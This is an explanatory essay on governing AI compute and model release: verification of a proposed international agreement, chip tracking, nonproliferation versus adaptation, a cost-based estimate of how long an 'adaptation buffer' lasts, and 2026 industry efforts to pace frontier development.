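### Cost, verification and banned research

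The agreement would require very large sacrifices. Scher and colleagues accept that people would lose useful AI, that the United States would give up its lead, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies these losses. Many people who accepted that number would agree, but expert estimates vary widely, and someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand could reasonably reject the agreement. Scher and colleagues also concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign.

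They expect critics to say that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. They answer that letting a few companies build superintelligence would concentrate power much more. This is a fair reply, but it is weak for anyone who doesn't think superintelligence is close.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even quite soon, but most of the methods they examined needed years of development. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras straight away. Proving what the chips are doing is harder. Inspectors could rerun part of a declared job to check it, but only on computers that both sides trust. They could also limit how much data flows between groups of chips, so that a group can run models for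 users but can't usefully join a large training run elsewhere.

Distributed training, which spreads a run over several sites, makes limits on training harder to enforce, because a cheating state could divide a banned run among clusters that look harmless. Scher and Thiergart concluded that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Clustered computers posed the same problem in the 1990s, although AI chips need fast connections with one another to train well, so splitting up a run still makes it less efficient.

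An agreement would also have to cover existing chips. Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring only new chips isn't enough, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A country that broke the agreement might move quickly, since it would already have its data centres. Destroying the chips would give other countries perhaps a decade to respond, but the team rejected this as too costly, preferring to keep existing AI in use. Falling costs make that compromise riskier every year, because the same chips can train a better model.

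The restrictions on research are the most controversial part, and the team says it dislikes them. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the relevant methods, which makes interviews and whistleblower protection feasible. But governments would have to decide which research is too dangerous, and many of the methods that make training cheaper also improve ordinary software. Improvements in training data would be especially hard to police, since cleaning a collection of text does not resemble weapons work. Governments have kept some nuclear research secret for decades, but most of it took place in government laboratories, while AI researchers already publish openly around the world.

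### What governments couldn't undo

In August 2026, Barnett, who also worked on the proposed agreement, examined how governments might lose the ability to impose one. Barnett listed 15 developments that would make restraint harder, and rated four as reversible (including lobbying by AI companies), six as difficult to reverse, and five as almost impossible to reverse. Those five are continued progress in methods, new kinds of AI that need less compute, and the creation, release or independent spread of a catastrophically dangerous model.

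The rating for methods seems right, because a government can't make researchers forget a better way to train a model. It can search for hidden chips, although Barnett thinks this would take a lot of political will. If one consumer graphics card could eventually train a dangerous model, limits on compute would probably stop working altogether.

Once a dangerous model existed, limiting its use would be far harder than limiting training. Inspectors would have to detect forbidden tasks or check that even small clusters ran only approved models. The proposed agreement avoids this problem by assuming that existing models aren't catastrophically dangerous. Barnett defines "catastrophically dangerous" fairly broadly, to include models that could greatly speed up the development of a worse one. One such model with open weights would undermine the plan, however strictly training was limited afterwards.

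Barnett doesn't estimate how likely any of the 15 developments is, and admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. Barnett therefore advises acting early, for example by tracking chips, limiting the spread of chip-making equipment and developing ways to monitor what chips do, and expects these steps to cost relatively little today. That is plausible for tracking, but the cancelled cloud contracts suggest that restrictions on who may use chips can be expensive.

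American policy in 2026 partly conflicts with this advice. Barnett would rather have small buyers rent computing from large data centres than own chips, because rented chips stay where inspectors can find them. The United States now considers selling H200s for use inside China while making it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips elsewhere. That could slow Chinese developers, but it also gives them a reason to do more of their computing in China, where foreign inspectors have no access.

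## Whether to restrict, delay or prepare

Limits on chips and training get weaker as methods improve. Governments could enforce them more strictly, build defences against the capabilities they expect to spread, or use the limits to delay the spread while they build those defences. Most people in this debate agree that AI could help terrorists do great harm, but they disagree about how long anyone can keep a capability rare and how much money and freedom the attempt is worth.

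### Treating chips like enriched uranium

The best-known case for strict control is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. They expect great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might give one state dominance. Such threats work less well on terrorists, who are less predictable, so the three want to keep dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands altogether.

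One proposal is for governments to track advanced chips, and for companies to guard the weights of their strongest models and block dangerous requests. Anyone selling high-end chips would need a licence that names the buyer, and officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. New firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip, could let the chip estimate its location from signal delays and shut down in the wrong country.

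They don't try to keep model weights from the most capable foreign intelligence services. They think doing so could take years and would drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They worry more about public release, which would give a dangerous model to everyone at once.

The plan needs China's help. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States cooperated with both the Soviet Union and China on weapons of mass destruction, out of self-preservation. Some unofficial groundwork exists in a dialogue between Americans and Chinese that began in 2019. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by its members on whether the two countries could coordinate against misuse of AI by such groups.

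All this assumes that dangerous AI will keep needing a lot of computing power. As evidence, Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between a model's training compute and its test performance. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because larger models also tend to be newer, so some of the apparent effect of compute comes from better methods. And even if the correlation were perfect among this year's models, next year's could need a tenth of the compute for the same score.

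### An ever smaller amount to control

In April 2025, Toner replied in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* with a thought experiment in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could watch the big enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective every year.

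Toner, a former OpenAI board member, distinguishes two aims that people often confuse. A government may want to limit who can build the best AI, and export controls can help with this because building it takes an enormous cluster of chips. It may also want to stop anyone from getting a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, but export controls are useless for this once eight chips in a basement are enough.

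Satellites can easily spot an undeclared data centre with thousands of chips, as Hendrycks and colleagues say, but not a room with the few dozen that may eventually be enough to match an older model. Location checks built into chips would reveal a small cluster as readily as a large one. But they wouldn't stop somebody in a country where the chips are allowed, and they would eventually have to cover gaming cards too.

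The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that restricting nuclear weapons also took an inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It argues that enforcement was somewhat workable only because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

Strict control also concentrates power. Businesses and researchers everywhere use AI, so an authority that decided which of them could have a strong model would have a great deal of influence over ordinary economic life. Supporters of strict control can answer that governments already have a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and that a long chain of command makes it hard for one person to abuse them. But that monopoly gives governments less influence over ordinary economic life, because few civilians have any use for a warhead.

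### Preparing for wide availability

The alternative is to make the capability less harmful once people have it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this adaptation and divides it into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and repairing the damage. In its example, a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access. The company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise such emails (defence), and keep some false documents on its servers so that a thief can't rely on what he steals (remedy).

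None of these measures depends on who trained the model, which matters more as the number of developers grows. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 29 organisations had, by 2024, trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. Adaptation also leaves students and scientists free to use knowledge that a filter might block. Bernardi and colleagues still want some control over models, including staged release, in which a company widens access gradually.

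Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period before a capability spreads. During this period, governments know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. They could prepare by helping power and water companies improve their security, stockpiling protective equipment, screening DNA orders and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner offers these as examples and claims no expertise in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

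There are two good objections. The first is that some attacks may have no adequate defence. Heim and Pilz advise governments to prepare ways of restricting compute before a capability for such attacks appears. The second is that institutions are slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that it took decades to act on the known dangers of smoking. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive together.

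### How long a buffer lasts

If attackers had to train their own model, the length of the buffer would depend on how far the cost had to fall to reach their budget, and how fast it fell:

buffer in years = ln(first cost / attacker's budget) / ln *f*

For a capability that first costs $100 million, with *f* again the yearly fall in cost:

| Attacker's budget | Fall needed | At 1.5× a year | At 3× a year | At 10× a year |
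|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10× | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| $1 million | 100× | 11.4 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| $100,000 | 1,000× | 17 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |

The 1.5× column assumes that only chips improve. The other two assume that only methods improve, at a low and a middling estimated rate. If chips improve as well, a hundredfold fall in cost takes 3.1 years instead of 4.2 at the low rate, and 1.7 years instead of 2 at the middling rate.

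A control that doubles an attacker's costs extends the buffer only by the time costs take to halve, which is a matter of months if they fall 3× a year or faster. Slowing the yearly fall from 10× to 3× would more than double the whole buffer. Keeping efficient methods secret could therefore gain more time than making chips expensive, although rivals would keep finding their own.

But attackers don't have to train anything if somebody else releases the weights. Anyone could download a model at least as good as Mythos Preview about seven months after Anthropic restricted it. In seven months, costs fall about twofold at 3× a year and fourfold at 10×, so a developer with between a quarter and half of the leader's budget can catch up. If that developer publishes the weights, the buffer ends for everyone. How long the buffer lasts therefore depends more on the budget of the richest developer willing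 to publish than on the budget of the attackers.

An agreement not to publish the most dangerous models could in principle extend the buffer from months to years. It would have to include Chinese companies, which make most of the best open-weight models. Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that these companies may accept part of the case for such an agreement.

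Theft would still be a problem. Suppose five developers have the capability, and each has a one-in-ten chance of having its model weights stolen in any year. The chance that all five avoid theft for two years is 35%. More developers reach the capability as it gets cheaper, so the chance of a theft in any year rises during a delay.

Part of the buffer also passes before anyone can use it to prepare. If a company takes three months to recognise what its model can do and warn defenders, they have only four months left of a seven-month buffer. Toner therefore wants better forecasts as well as limited efforts to delay the spread of dangerous models.

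Screening DNA orders, one of the measures on Toner's list, shows how slowly defences can arrive. In April 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. The new American screening policy takes full effect two and a half years later. Toner may have dated the start of the buffer too early, since novices in the 2025 laboratory trial gained little from AI. But the policy still takes eleven months from announcement to full effect, longer than the seven months that Mythos Preview's restrictions lasted.

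### Delay that somebody uses

These numbers support a mixture of delay and preparation. Toner supports keeping new capabilities private for a while, and has found that many people who talk about nonproliferation mean only a delay of a year or two. Heim and Pilz also think delay may be rational if governments use the time. Delay is most useful when a defence is possible but not ready. If a threat has no foreseeable defence, a short delay only postpones the harm. The case for lasting restrictions is strongest for these threats, even though such restrictions are the hardest to maintain.

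In 2026, people at the leading AI companies began to ask for delay, mainly because they feared losing control of AI that helps to build its successors. In July, 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. On 12 September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

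*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models are strong enough, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

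That second essay, published on 30 November, announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety projects and wants to improve the security of its model weights. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on improving later models. In *Today's AI safety posts*, Reece (2026) thinks even this short wait would help to prevent a runaway loop.

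Slowing the frontier postpones the day a capability first appears, but it shortens the buffer after that day if followers keep their pace. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If all the American companies waited six weeks, they would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Followers would probably slow down a little too, since they learn from the leaders' methods and distil their models. Defenders who already know what is coming, as they do with flaws in old hospital equipment, would gain the full six weeks.

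The delay is also short compared with recent progress. ABC News reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year ago. At that speed, a company could stop for six weeks and be back on last year's schedule six weeks after resuming.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A slowdown that binds everyone tends to preserve the leader's position, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong. Amodei partly addresses this concern by asking for binding laws and for outside evaluators inside the companies. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with much of the proposed legislation but considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

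### Keeping models inside the company

A company can also train a model without releasing it. Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would prevent customers from misusing the models and rivals from distilling them, but the weights could still leak. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

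Withholding a model can also waste the buffer. Other developers may reach the same capability within weeks, as OpenAI seems to have done after Mythos Preview, and defenders can't prepare for a capability they don't know exists. A company that withholds a model would need to tell governments what the model can do and give trusted defenders some access. The company would also have an advantage over everyone else, which raises concerns about concentrated power. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says competition helps prevent such concentration, but also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

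AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the US government begin with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. According to the paper, the government could require American companies to slow down even if it had little time to set up the rules.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals before Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, none of which is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That would not stop someone from stealing a model before its release, so Amodei's proposal to block training as well as deployment covers more of the risk.

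An American law can't recall model weights that a Chinese company has published. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's answer to competition from China includes support for three bills on chip controls. The bills could slow Chinese developers, but they wouldn't stop a company that already has enough chips from releasing the models it trains.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go furthest by letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If open-weight models keep trailing the best models by six to eight months, they could before that match today's best models and then those models' successors.
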